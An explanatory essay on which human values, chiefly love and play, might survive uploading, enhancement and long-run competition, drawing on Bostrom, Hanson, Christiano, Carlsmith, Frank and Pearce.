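# Which human values would survive radical changes to minds and bodies, and how fragile value is

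## What the question asks

Humans love their children, play, make friends and ask questions out of curiosity. Natural selection shaped the brains behind this behavior over the long period when our ancestors lived by hunting and gathering. People may one day radically alter their brains and bodies, run as software, or be replaced by minds of a different design. Philosophers and futurists disagree about whether love, play and curiosity would survive such changes, whether they deserve to, and how much the future would lose without them. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what is good.

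### A mother and an adopted child

A woman adopts an unrelated infant boy. She feeds him at night, worries over his fevers and would give up a great deal for him, though none of this passes on her genes. Biologists explain maternal love by descent, because a mother's children carry her genes, and mothers who cared for their infants left more descendants, who inherited the disposition to care. That account describes the evolved function of her love, meaning the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait. Her own aim is for the boy to be well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and human values, makes this point in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, and adds that mothers love their children for the children's own sake, not for their genes.

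On outward measures, adoptive parents do not seem to love their children less than birth mothers do. If they did, the case would prove little. The sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared the time and other resources that adoptive and biological parents spend on their children. Newswise reported the result in 2007 under the title *Adoptive parents invest as much in raising children as biological parents do*. In *Adoption Status and Parental Investments*, Gibby, Wikle and Thomas (2021) report that more recent studies found equal or greater investment by adoptive parents. They also point out that most of those studies compared different families with one another, so some of the effect may come from the kind of household that adopts.

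*Foster Mother–Infant Bonding* (Bick, Dozier and colleagues, 2013) measured something closer to love than hours or money. It followed about forty foster mothers. Each mother cuddled her foster infant for half an hour, and the researchers then measured her oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and social bonding. In the first two months of a placement, mothers who produced more oxytocin showed more delight when they played with the infant, and their brains responded more strongly to pictures of infants' faces in general. Three months later, oxytocin was still correlated with delight, and now also with the brain's response to the face of the mother's own foster child. The study had no birth mothers for comparison, and a correlation cannot show that the hormone produced the delight, but the pattern is what we would expect if bonding works through the same mechanism in foster and birth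 mothers. *Brain plasticity in pregnancy and the postpartum period*, a review of research on mothers' brains, cites this result in concluding that the hormonal changes of pregnancy are neither necessary nor sufficient for a loving bond. Even virgin female rats begin to mother pups after spending enough time with them.

### Why organisms do not calculate fitness

Selection can produce a love that extends to a stranger's child because organisms are "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers", as Tooby and Cosmides (2015), two founders of evolutionary psychology, put it. They start from the observation that a behaviour such as running is neither good nor bad for survival in itself, since running away from a lion helps and running towards one does not. Selection therefore favours circuits that link information to behaviour, such as one that triggers flight at the sight of a stalking lion. Circuits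 that led to more offspring, on average and over many generations, became standard in the species. They still operate today, whether or not the resulting behaviour spreads anyone's genes.

Tooby and Cosmides also argue that neither evolution nor an engineer could, even in principle, build a device that works out which action in any situation will leave the most descendants in the long run. Human behavior supports their argument. Many men pay for sex with prostitutes who they hope are using contraception, while sperm banks, which offer a good chance of offspring, have to pay men to donate. In wealthy nations, the people who can afford more children choose to have fewer. These facts are strong evidence against the idea that people pursue reproduction for its own sake, but they don't show what people pursue instead.

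Adoption is a similar case. According to Tooby and Cosmides, human ancestors typically lived in bands of 50 to 150 people, many of them close relatives. A circuit that attached an adult to whichever infant she held and fed every day would presumably have benefited her kin most of the time, even if it didn't check whether the infant was related to her. Today the same circuit would also attach her to an unrelated child she adopted.

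Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, also on Read the Sequences, distinguishes four things that "purpose" can refer to: a trait's cause, its physical shape, its consequence and its meaning to the person who has it. His example is the taste for sugar. Its cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor wired to circuits that make the eater want more. Its consequence today is often weight gain, even though the taste evolved because it was beneficial. None of these three determines what eating chocolate means to the eater. The same distinctions apply to the mother's love. Its cause is ancestors whose care kept their infants alive, and its shape is hormones and circuits that respond to a baby. Its consequence is that a boy who doesn't carry her genes reaches adulthood, and its meaning to her is that he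 matters.

### Final and instrumental value

The worth of her love is a separate question, and philosophers have a standard way to approach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces it with a series of questions. Why is it good to help people in need? Because it is good that they have what they need. Why is that good? Perhaps because it brings them pleasure. And what is good about pleasure? At some point the only answer left is "it just is". Something that is good in this way, for its own sake, has final value. The things that were good only because they led to it have instrumental value. A visit to the dentist has only instrumental value for nearly everyone. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of candidates for final value includes love, friendship, mutual affection, knowledge, adventure and novelty. Some items on the list are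 clearly related to curiosity, but play is not named.

Many writers use "intrinsic value" for the same idea. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, objected that this usage conflates two contrasts. One is between ends and means. The other is between value that a thing has through its own internal properties and value that it has through its relations to other things. A thing can be valuable as an end because of its relations to other things. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested that the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake. It would owe that value to its history, so an identical pen from the same box would not share it. Parental love could be like the pen, if its worth depends on a tie to one particular child. A future might then hold any number of loving states of mind and still lack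 what was good about the mother's love. The encyclopedia describes "final" as the more suitable word but keeps "intrinsic" out of respect for tradition.

One thing can have both kinds of value. Love gets children raised and may also be good in itself. Evolved function, however, is not a kind of value. That love spread genes is a historical fact, and it makes love a useful means only for someone who thinks spreading genes is worthwhile. The adoptive mother's love does not serve its evolved function, but it may have as much final value as any other love.

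The pragmatist philosopher John Dewey would have distrusted any attempt to list the values that would survive. He held that in a changing world, what is an end in one setting becomes a means in another, so a timeless list of ends is a mistake. His warning has some force here, since radical change would strain a fixed list, and it is a reason to treat any list as provisional. Monroe Beardsley later went further and argued that nothing has intrinsic value, partly on the ground that nobody could ever know of it. The encyclopedia's reply, that a thing can have a property whether or not anyone can find out, seems right.

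### Four kinds of transformation

Predictions about love depend on what happens to the mind that loves. Writers on the subject consider four rather different kinds of change.

Drugs, hormones and gene editing strengthen or weaken particular systems in the brain, but leave the body, the memories and nearly all of the brain's evolved architecture intact. Such a narrow change can still affect love. *The Role of Oxytocin and the Effect of Stress During Childbirth* reports that mice without the oxytocin receptor abandon their pups more often than ordinary mice do.

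If people lived much longer and stayed healthy, they would keep every drive and emotion they have now, but their circumstances would change. A person of 300 might have outlived several marriages and would have spent only a small part of life with young children.

An upload, or emulation, is a mind that runs as software copied from a scanned brain. A faithful copy would keep memories, character and attachments, including the mother's attachment to her son. It would have no glands, hunger or ageing unless someone simulated them, and anyone with access to the file could duplicate or edit it.

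Successors with a different design, such as AI systems not closely modeled on the human brain, might not keep any part of human psychology. They would have love or curiosity only if someone built it in, if they learned it from human culture, or if many kinds of minds tend to develop it.

The word "posthuman" doesn't correspond to any one of these four. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as the appreciation of music or humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. One capacity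 is enough, so a healthy 300-year-old with an ordinary mind would qualify, and so would a being with an immense intellect that cared for nobody. A being could therefore be posthuman whatever its values. Bostrom argues separately that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be very good for human beings, though he grants that other posthuman lives could be wretched.

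### Persistence, worth and loss

Part of the trouble in this debate comes from the word "values", which can mean what people care about or what is in fact good. Whether love will persist is a question about what future minds will care about, and the answer depends on competition, technology and choice. Whether love is worth keeping is an ethical question. How much would be lost without love is also an ethical question, but the answer depends on what else the future contains and how different goods combine.

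Love could disappear even if it was well worth keeping. Suppose that uploads who form no attachments earn more than uploads who do, and make more copies of themselves, until after some centuries nobody loves anybody. This would show that love was a competitive disadvantage, but it would give no reason to think love worthless. Nor would the fact that nobody mourned it, since the beings who remained would lack the concern that makes people mourn.

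Love could also persist and be worth nothing. The taste for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce, and it has persisted now that sugar is plentiful. If parental love were valuable only because it gets helpless infants raised, and future people came into existence as adults, any parental attachment they still felt would be a similar leftover. Displays of affection might also survive because they win trust, even with no feeling behind them, but most people would deny that such displays had the worth of love.

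People who agree that love has worth can also disagree about how much would be lost without it. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake, so for them a future without love loses only the pleasure love would have brought, which another source could replace. G. E. Moore, writing in 1912, thought this absurd. He said it implied that a world of pleasure alone, with no knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty or moral qualities, would be better than a world with all of those and slightly less pleasure. Even people who side with Moore can disagree about the size of the loss. If the values of different goods simply add up, losing love removes only love's share of the total, but if other goods lose their worth in a life without love, losing it might remove nearly all the value. The thesis of value fragility holds that strong optimisation for slightly different values yields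 a future of little worth by the original ones. This is a claim about the size of the loss, so someone can accept it and still expect love to last.

### Values on reflection

Present-day people are imperfect judges of which values are worth keeping, because they are ignorant of much, reason hastily, and have cravings they would rather not have. Many writers therefore appeal to values on reflection, meaning what a person would endorse after long, well-informed thought. Yudkowsky (2004) gives a well-known version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it, the AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, understood themselves perfectly, and had more self-control or more power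 to change themselves. It would act on those wishes only as far as most people's wishes agreed. People might agree on little beyond a few basics, such as not wanting to be used as raw material for paperclips.

Someone who reflects on a desire may keep it but wish to change its side effects. Yudkowsky likes chocolate and wishes it did less harm, and he would accept redesigning either the chocolate or his biochemistry. The adoptive mother might reason the same way when she learns why evolution gave her the capacity to love. She could decide that this history is irrelevant to her son, and wish only that the same love brought less fear.

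Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, objects to the appeal to reflection on the grounds that people cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and have to make themselves, often here and now. Radical transformation adds to the problem because it changes the person who is reflecting. A mother who took a drug that dulled attachment might, after long thought, approve of having taken it, while without the drug she might be appalled. Reflection can expose factual errors and hasty judgments, but it cannot settle which verdict to trust when two starting points lead to different stable ones.

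There are five broad views on these questions: that competition will remove love and play; that love was only a tool; that love is an evolutionary accident worth keeping; that it needs a human body and human limits; and that redesigned people would keep and deepen it. Four questions can help test these views: what happens to love and values when bodies and brains change today, how much is lost when slightly wrong values are strongly optimised, how few possible futures would be very good, and whether different minds would arrive at the same values.

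## The view that competition will remove love and play

Love and play take time and energy that a mind could spend on working or making more minds like itself. Minds without love or play could therefore outcompete the rest, even if nobody disliked love or chose a world without it.

Bostrom (2004) develops this worry in detail in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He disputes what he calls the Panglossian view, that because evolution has led from unconscious life to language, science and long lives, we can trust it to keep improving things. Bostrom doubts that this record is strong evidence. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. Anyone looking back would be living on one of the exceptions and would see an unbroken run of success. Even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, it could still reverse. Bostrom describes two futures in which life grows ever more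 complex while everything we care about disappears, and he argues that we have no strong reason either to expect or to dismiss them.

### Outsourcers and drudges

In one of these futures, people become uploads and make many copies of themselves. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and to connect the modules of different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the standards spread. An upload that can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts questions whether it needs to know arithmetic, and then whether it needs to know language. Eventually it hands over its personal decisions to executive modules that scan its goals and manage its assets. Some uploads still do their own thinking because they enjoy it, but they are less efficient, so their rivals outcompete them.

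Bostrom compares the bundles of modules to corporations, which are complicated and powerful but which most people believe have no experiences beyond those of their staff. If no whole minds remained inside the bundles, the result could be a very sophisticated and wealthy economy with no one to enjoy it. He does not object to silicon as such, and thinks a conscious machine would matter as much as a conscious human.

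The scenario depends on whole minds being inefficient, and they might not be. A mind's mathematics module may have to fit its language module so closely that splitting minds up would never be more efficient. Bostrom grants this but replies that human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and that the best design could be very different once anyone can copy modules at will and link them at high bandwidth.

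In Bostrom's other future, everyone stays conscious, but life is all work. He suggests that much of the meaning of human life comes from enjoying things like humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting for their own sake. A taste for these things helped our ancestors reproduce, but in future the fittest way to live might be constant drudgery, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those who remain conscious and keep the older interests, and in both futures others outcompete them.

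How bad the second future would be depends on what has final value. One reader of *The Future of Sex*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, pointed out that redesigned minds could enjoy drudgery intensely, and that work on the eighth decimal might take a good deal of skill and thought. A hedonist should then not object to this future, but someone who agrees with Moore would still think it worse for lacking love and friendship, even if the workers were happy.

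### Why the present is a poor guide

Love and play have survived every earlier round of competition, but Bostrom thinks this should not reassure us, because present-day humans are in what he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. Our dispositions evolved for conditions that no longer hold, and selection has not had time to catch up. If technology and society stopped changing, he would expect selection to catch up. People might evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive aversion to contraception, or a culture that favoured large families might spread before genes had time to change. As an example of such a culture, he cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

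Slow reproduction also protects us. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, and a human couple can have only about one child a year, who then takes about fifteen years to mature. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult from the start, so the number of uploads could double in days. No economy could keep pace for long. Even if it spread into space in all directions at the speed of light, the resources within reach would grow only polynomially, while the population grew exponentially. Without limits on copying, income would fall until it barely covered the cost of staying in existence. Uploads could then afford to spend time with friends only if it made them better workers.

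The comfort of the last two centuries is little evidence about a world of uploads. The Hutterites, though, count against the expectation that selection will remove love. They have reproduced about as fast as humans can while raising their children in families. Among biological humans, selection for having more children is probably also selection for liking to look after them. Bostrom's worry applies much more strongly to minds that can reproduce without raising children.

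### Whether display would save art, humour and love

The disequilibrium cannot explain everything that looks wasteful in human life, since people in the Pleistocene already did many things with no narrow practical use. One explanation is that behaviour that uses a lot of time or energy works as a signal that is hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an extravagant tail, so peahens benefit from preferring males that have one. Perhaps future minds will also need to impress one another, and will keep poetry and jokes for that purpose.

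Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that competition would preserve displays such as poetry. First, many of the showiest displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads that reproduce by copying don't need mates. Second, advanced minds might be able to prove their qualities with less effort. Lenders already trust bank statements more than designer suits, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make a poem unnecessary as proof. Third, a display can consume great resources and still be worth nothing in itself. Bostrom says future signals might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying accumulated wealth.

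Hanson disagrees about the auditor, arguing in *The Future of Sex* that even someone who can look directly inside a complex mind will usually find no one place where its loyalties or overall abilities are stored. They are spread through the whole mind and show best in behaviour. Minds that form long alliances will therefore have to keep testing each other, and humans already have elaborate ways to do this through flirtation, jealousy, romance and slowly deepening commitment. Hanson expects our descendants to evolve from us in small steps and to modify complex modules that work, because building new ones takes a lot of work. Long after sexual reproduction has ended, minds choosing partners for a joint task might still feel something like attachment and intimacy. His book *The Age of Em* (2016), about an economy run by uploads, likewise treats early uploads as emotionally human.

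If an auditor could check a mind's loyalty as easily as a bank checks a balance, romance would lose most of the function that Hanson assigns to it. Reuse also protects only the attachments that help allies work together, so it would not protect love for someone who will never be useful, such as a dying parent. Nor does it give any reason to expect that anyone would adopt an unrelated infant.

### Descendants who want descendants

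Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, predicts a much larger change over a longer period: with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply know that they value having more descendants. He accepts that humans do not yet aim at reproduction as such, but have what he calls a big mess of opaque habits and desires. But humans can also think abstractly, and he argues that when conditions vary, an abstract goal is a better guide to leaving descendants than a collection of habits. He finds this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

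The prediction holds regardless of who is in charge. If a world democracy rationed reproduction, selection would favour those who were good at influencing it, and if a dictator did, selection would favour those who won the dictator's approval. The prediction also holds whether the descendants are biological or artificial, and whether they reproduce individually or as whole communities, provided that selection is strong enough.

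Hanson's argument needs only agents that have the abstract goal of reproducing and pursue it better than their rivals do. It is therefore compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's argument that no device could work out the most fertile action in every situation. Investors can't calculate the most profitable action in every situation either, but those who aim at profit still do rather well. Tooby and Cosmides do give a reason to expect that the change would be slow, and that fast habits would still guide much of the behavior of minds that had the abstract goal.

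Love could survive in such a world. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a debate in which Hanson distinguished values that have a function, which he expects to continue, from "spandrels", by-products of evolution that may not. An attachment that keeps a team together has a function. But minds of the kind Hanson predicts would keep it only until they found something that worked better, so love would become an instrumental value rather than a final one. Hanson later added that there may be equilibria in which maximising reproduction happens to serve other values too, though he thought it would be hard to stay in one.

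### Two ways of being outcompeted

A small difference in growth is enough to produce these outcomes. Suppose eudaemonic agents begin as 99% of a population and grow in number by 4% a year, because they spend some of their resources on love and play. Their rivals spend nothing on either and grow by 5%. With continuous growth, the ratio of eudaemonic agents to rivals after *t* years is 99 × e^(−0.01*t*). The two groups are equal in size after about 460 years, and after 1,000 years the eudaemonic agents make up about 0.45% of the population.

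Their numbers have risen throughout those thousand years. This is an example of one of the two meanings Bostrom gives for "outcompeted", in which a group may survive indefinitely, perhaps undiminished, while its share of the population and of total wealth shrinks towards zero. In the other meaning, which is the usual one in biology, rivals take over the group's resources and it dies out.

In the same example, the milder outcome can turn into the harsher one. With growth of 4% a year, each eudaemonic agent would have about 235 quadrillion successors after 1,000 years. A finite stock of matter and energy can't support that growth for long. Once resources run short, the rivals can keep growing only by taking what others have, and the eudaemonic agents survive only if something protects their property. Bostrom thinks it is questionable whether they could survive.

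He would call even the milder outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use matter and energy that could have gone into meaningful lives. This would be a loss of opportunity, since the shrinking minority could still love and play as much as before, and might be larger and richer than humanity is now. People who care mainly that love continues somewhere have less to fear from this outcome than people who care how much of the universe contains it.

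How long the eudaemonic agents would keep their majority depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If their rivals grew faster by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the majority would last about 4,600 years. The change could be very fast among uploads. If the eudaemonic uploads doubled in number every ten days and their rivals every nine, the majority would last about 20 months.

### The patient agent's reply

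In the example, eudaemonic agents fall behind because they spend on love and play as they go. They could instead save everything, grow at 5% like their rivals, keep their 99% share, and spend later. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Anyone who cares about the distant future, whatever they want from it, has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers. An agent that wants a universe of happy people will try to stop another from filling it with copies of itself. Christiano therefore thinks selection favours patience rather than selfishness, much as patient investors end up with most of the wealth.

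He gives two reasons why history looks different. Animals rarely reason backwards from distant goals, so until now the creatures that expanded were those whose drives led them to expand. Parents also cannot accurately copy their values into their children. A charitable foundation has the same problem, because each new set of staff pulls it back towards the values of the people available to hire. If agents could plan far ahead and fix the values of their successors, both obstacles would disappear.

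Others have applied the idea to a race for the stars between a civilisation that wants to create happy lives and one that wants only to spread. Both send out self-replicating probes, which must carry huge amounts of data for navigation and manufacturing. Adding an instruction to create good lives once the race is over might take up a billionth of the probe's storage and slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the probe would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind. Error-correcting codes would protect the instruction from mutation.

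The reply works only if this race ends, and it does, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. In the growth example, eudaemonic agents who lagged by only a hundredth of a percentage point would lose their majority after about 46,000 years. If competition never eased, even agents with no handicap would never reach a safe moment to start spending. They would behave forever like Hanson's lovers of descendants, keeping the instruction to love but never carrying it out.

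Love is also hard to postpone, since a mother cannot put off loving her son until the galaxies are settled. Carlsmith (2025), in a talk on whether goodness can compete, distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the thing valued. When parents hire a guard for their children, the parents supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what is valued. Highly competitive AI systems might similarly fight and trade on behalf of people who went on loving and playing. Those people would still use some resources, but the amount could be small compared with what the AI systems reinvested.

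The reply also assumes that people can build agents whose values stay fixed. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's argument, identifies an unstated premise that each generation creates the next and guides it by its own values. A commenter on the original essay objected that agents with stable values might be too inefficient to survive among other designs. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle the problem between 50% and 90%.

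Even perfectly stable values could be a handicap. Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that writers on this subject often treat as one. In an arms race, every side would prefer to spend less, so a credible agreement can help them all. The second problem is what he calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and an agreement does not help against them. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Agents that wanted the galaxy for anything else could not copy this without destroying what they were competing for. Good agents may also refuse to lie or exploit, have frail biological humans to protect, and spend resources on preventing value drift when their rivals don't.

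Carlsmith is unsure how often such handicaps would be decisive. Some of his acquaintances are confident that defence beats attack in space, which would let a modest eudaemonic civilisation hold what it has, but he is not. He is also unsure that a locust world would be worthless, since its inhabitants would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself and the world. He is more doubtful that such a world would contain love, because competition may reward cooperation but gives little reason to be kind to the weak.

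### Changing what wins

Bostrom considers preventing fitness-maximising agents from ever arising, but rejects the idea. Careful copying can stop random mutations, but learning, growth and new combinations of modules would still produce surprises, and a society static enough to prevent those would be undesirable in itself. And some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply.

Bostrom's remedy is to change the fitness function, the conditions that determine which agents multiply. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay whole and keep their interests. In the growth example, a tax that cut the rivals' growth by one percentage point would hold the eudaemonic share at 99% indefinitely. The rivals could keep doing useful work, and Bostrom thinks many would be harmless or helpful.

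Bostrom doubts that people who value love could ensure its survival by paying for it themselves. More productive rivals might seize the property of eudaemonic agents or turn the law against them. Eudaemonic agents might also change their preferences, or have offspring who did not share them. And the existence of such agents in the far future is a public good. A million people may want it, but each can see that one contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

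A single country could not solve the problem either. If it taxed its most productive agents, it would grow more slowly than a neighbour that did not, and the same arithmetic of the 4% and the 5% would apply to countries too. It might even abandon the tax in advance because it expected to be defeated. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a shared moral code with some means of enforcing itself. He admits that a singleton might also make oppression global and permanent.

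Hanson also thinks the only way to prevent this is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl, and he considers the drawbacks too great. It would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens. He also fears that a society unable to change with the universe around it would decay, clinging to its old values as its influence declined. In Lantz's paraphrase, he would rather have descendants who spread through the galaxies with very different values than ones who stayed recognisable but decayed in one solar system. In *Earth: A Status Report* he accepts that evolution will go on changing his descendants, including their values where necessary.

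This objection applies only partly to Bostrom, because he wants to redirect selection, not halt it, and his singleton leaves room for novelty and experiment. Hanson's remark about governments is more damaging. Selection would continue inside the singleton and favour whoever was best at getting the subsidies, so a subsidy for loving minds would go to any mind that the inspectors took to be loving. Carlsmith accepts that constraining competition could bring tyranny or stagnation, and compares it to Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint, at least against locusts.

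### Cultural drift

In his recent writing, Hanson worries that humanity now has too little selection. He argues in *Our Big Oops* (2025) that cultures stay adapted only if there are many of them, bad ones fail, and both the cultures and their surroundings change slowly enough. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease eliminated those that went wrong. Today, he says, one elite culture dominates the world, activists change it quickly for reasons unrelated to survival, and peace and wealth keep its mistakes from being fatal. He expects norms to drift away from what is adaptive, partly back towards those of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less work, religion and fertility.

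If Hanson is right, play is currently gaining ground because competition has slackened, as one would expect in a disequilibrium. He does not think this will last. On current trends, he forecasts that world population and the economy will peak and decline, and that small, insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who double about every twenty years, will come to dominate within a few centuries. Doubling at that rate for three hundred years would multiply a group by about 33,000, but that is a long time to extrapolate a birth rate, and members can leave. Even if the forecast held, the dominant groups would have large families and strong communities, very unlike Bostrom's drudges. Hanson expects these groups to grow rich in turn and start drifting again.

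He offers love affairs as a small-scale model of the process. In *Romantic Decay as Cultural Drift*, also from 2025, he suggests that a couple develops a tiny culture of mutual expectations, which shifts from one pattern to another, without either partner intending it, until the relationship seems hopeless. One reader attributed the decline to regression to the mean, since people start romances at unusually good moments and later moments are usually worse. That explains much of the decline without appealing to culture, so the comparison is better as an illustration than as evidence about civilisations.

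In October 2026, Hanson was still arguing on his blog *Overcoming Bias* that civilisations may keep falling and rising unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. He thinks the biggest obstacle to ending this cycle is moral. In *Your Conscience Is Not a Moral Oracle*, he argues that people will have to stop treating conscience as direct evidence about morality. The conviction that love is worth keeping, even where it gives no competitive advantage, presumably rests on that kind of evidence. Conscience may well be unreliable, but reproductive success is no better a guide. To take Bostrom's example, a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its victory would not be a good thing.

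## The view that love was only a tool

Someone could accept every forecast about competition and still not mind losing love, because they think love was only ever valuable for what it accomplished. On this view, if something else accomplishes the same things, losing love is no worse than losing the telegraph. The simplest argument for this view is as follows.

1. Love evolved because it secured commitment between partners and care for children.
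2. Other means could secure commitment and care better.
3. Whatever exists as a means loses its worth once something better replaces it.
4. So love will lose its worth once those other means are available.

The second premise is a forecast about technology, and Hanson doubts that anyone will be able to read loyalty directly from a complex mind. If the forecast comes true, unbreakable contracts will hold couples together, and machines will feed, comfort and teach children better than any parent does. The argument then depends on what love evolved to do, and on whether its origin as a means determines its value.

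### Frank's commitment model

Kinship explains why parents care for their children. It is harder to explain why love between partners evolved, since it leads people to do things that look bad for them, such as staying for decades with someone who has fallen ill. The economist Robert Frank gives probably the best explanation in *Passions within Reason* (1988).

Frank starts from what he calls commitment problems, situations in which people would gain by binding themselves now to act against their own interests later. Two people looking for a partner cannot search forever, so each settles for someone good enough, knowing that a better match probably exists. A home and children are worth the investment only if each expects the other to stay. If both are purely calculating, each knows that the other will leave when someone better comes along, so neither invests much and both are worse off. A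 legal contract helps a little by making it expensive to leave, but it can't make a spouse kind. Love solves the problem because a person in love doesn't want to leave, and since this attachment didn't come from calculation, it need not end when a better match appears.

This works only if other people can detect love. Otherwise a cheat could feign it, collect the benefits of trust and leave. Frank argues that emotions leave traces that are hard to fake, such as blushing and the movement of facial muscles that few people can control. In his example, people pair up for a joint project. Two cooperators earn 4 each and two cheats earn 2 each, while a cheat paired with a cooperator earns 6 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Anyone can pay 1 to look carefully and tell cooperators from cheats.

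Let *h* be the share of cooperators in the population. A cooperator who checks for another cooperator earns 4 − 1 = 3, while one who trusts blindly earns 4*h* on average, so checking is worthwhile only when *h* is below 75%. Below that point, cooperators check, pair off with one another and earn 3, which leaves the cheats to pair with one another and earn 2, so cooperators multiply. Above it, cooperators stop checking and cheats earn more than they do, so cheats multiply. The population settles at about three-quarters cooperators. The model thus explains why real devotion survives and why some people still fake it.

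Frank later tested the detection step with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. In their 1993 study, students talked for half an hour and then played one round of a game in which each could cooperate or cheat. The students predicted better than chance who would cheat. This is decent evidence that people can read one another's intentions after a short conversation, but it is much weaker evidence about marriages, and it cannot show how love evolved.

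If Frank is right, his model is a problem for the view that love is only a tool. Love keeps a couple together only because neither partner loves in order to stay together. A husband who stayed to keep the benefits of his wife's trust would leave when those benefits ran out, and she would have reason to suspect this. On this account, selection favoured a disposition to care about another person for that person's own sake.

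### Whose purpose?

The third premise depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "exists as a means". The phrase can refer to a thing's evolved function, which is all that the first premise establishes, or to the purpose of someone who uses the thing to get something else. Love is a means only in the first sense, because it spread genes but people do not love in order to spread them.

The woman who adopted an unrelated boy does not love him in order to get him raised. If a machine could raise him better, she might well let it take over the night feeds because she loved him. Even if it did all her work, the machine could not replace the love that made her want the work done well.

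The premise is doubtful even for things that people made as means. Sailing ships carried cargo until steamships did it better, but many people still sail for the sake of sailing, and better engines don't make that worthless. When something better comes along, a thing loses instrumental value but keeps any final value it has.

A defender could repair the premise by saying that whatever has worth *only* as a means loses that worth once something replaces it. This is close to true, but the defender must then also assume that love has worth only as a means, which is the point in dispute.

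Some people give other, much stronger arguments that love has no special claim to be kept. It helps to ask whether each argument would make love worthless or only replaceable. A banknote is replaceable, because any other note of the same value will do just as well, but it isn't worthless.

### Pearce and the feeling of love

For a hedonist, love is good only because of how it feels. The philosopher Pearce (1995) builds on this idea in *The Hedonistic Imperative*. He treats value as a kind of experience that biology could maximise, and he calls for genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life.

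Pearce observes that people pursue happiness through many different things, including partners, prizes and children. He considers these routes indirect and inefficient, and thinks most of them do not work for long. Feedback mechanisms in the brain pull mood back towards a set level, so the joy of newly-weds and lottery winners fades. He would rather reset the level, first with better drugs and later by editing genes. People would then live on what he calls gradients of bliss, with moods that still vary but never become unpleasant.

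One of Pearce's examples comes from an American tuberculosis sanatorium in the early 1950s, where doctors gave veterans a drug called iproniazid. After a few weeks, many of them became exceptionally happy. Most had not been depressed before, and Pearce says that recovering their health does not explain the change and that they did not need increasing doses. If he is right, a chemical can lift mood for a long time without any change in a person's relationships or achievements. This is far short of permanent bliss, but his argument about value does not depend on how far the technology gets.

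If only the feeling matters, any source of it will do. In the extreme case, a rat with electrodes in its brain's reward circuitry will press a lever to stimulate itself for days, choosing this over food, sleep and sex. Pearce thinks a human version is feasible and would be a legitimate choice for those who wanted it. He assumes the rat is in bliss, but later research by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others suggests that the dopamine system produces wanting more than pleasure, so the rat may crave the lever without much enjoying it. If so, a hedonist could keep the theory but would have to look for a different circuit to stimulate.

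Pearce nonetheless expects his blissful descendants to be busy rather than pressing levers, because raised dopamine tends to strengthen motivation and widen the range of things that seem worth doing. He also expects them to feel love "more profoundly intense than anything we can now properly comprehend". This is consistent with his theory of value, in which love has value but can be replaced. Love would remain one of a great many pleasures for as long as people enjoyed it, but the theory gives no reason to keep it if something else pleased them more.

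The best reply is that love is about the person loved. The adoptive mother would refuse a pill that made her feel exactly as if her son were thriving while somebody was in fact neglecting him. Robert Nozick's experience machine extends the point to a whole simulated life. A hedonist can answer that the mother's refusal shows what she wants, not what is good, and that natural selection would have weeded out mothers who took the pill. That answer is fair, so such intuitions cannot refute hedonism outright.

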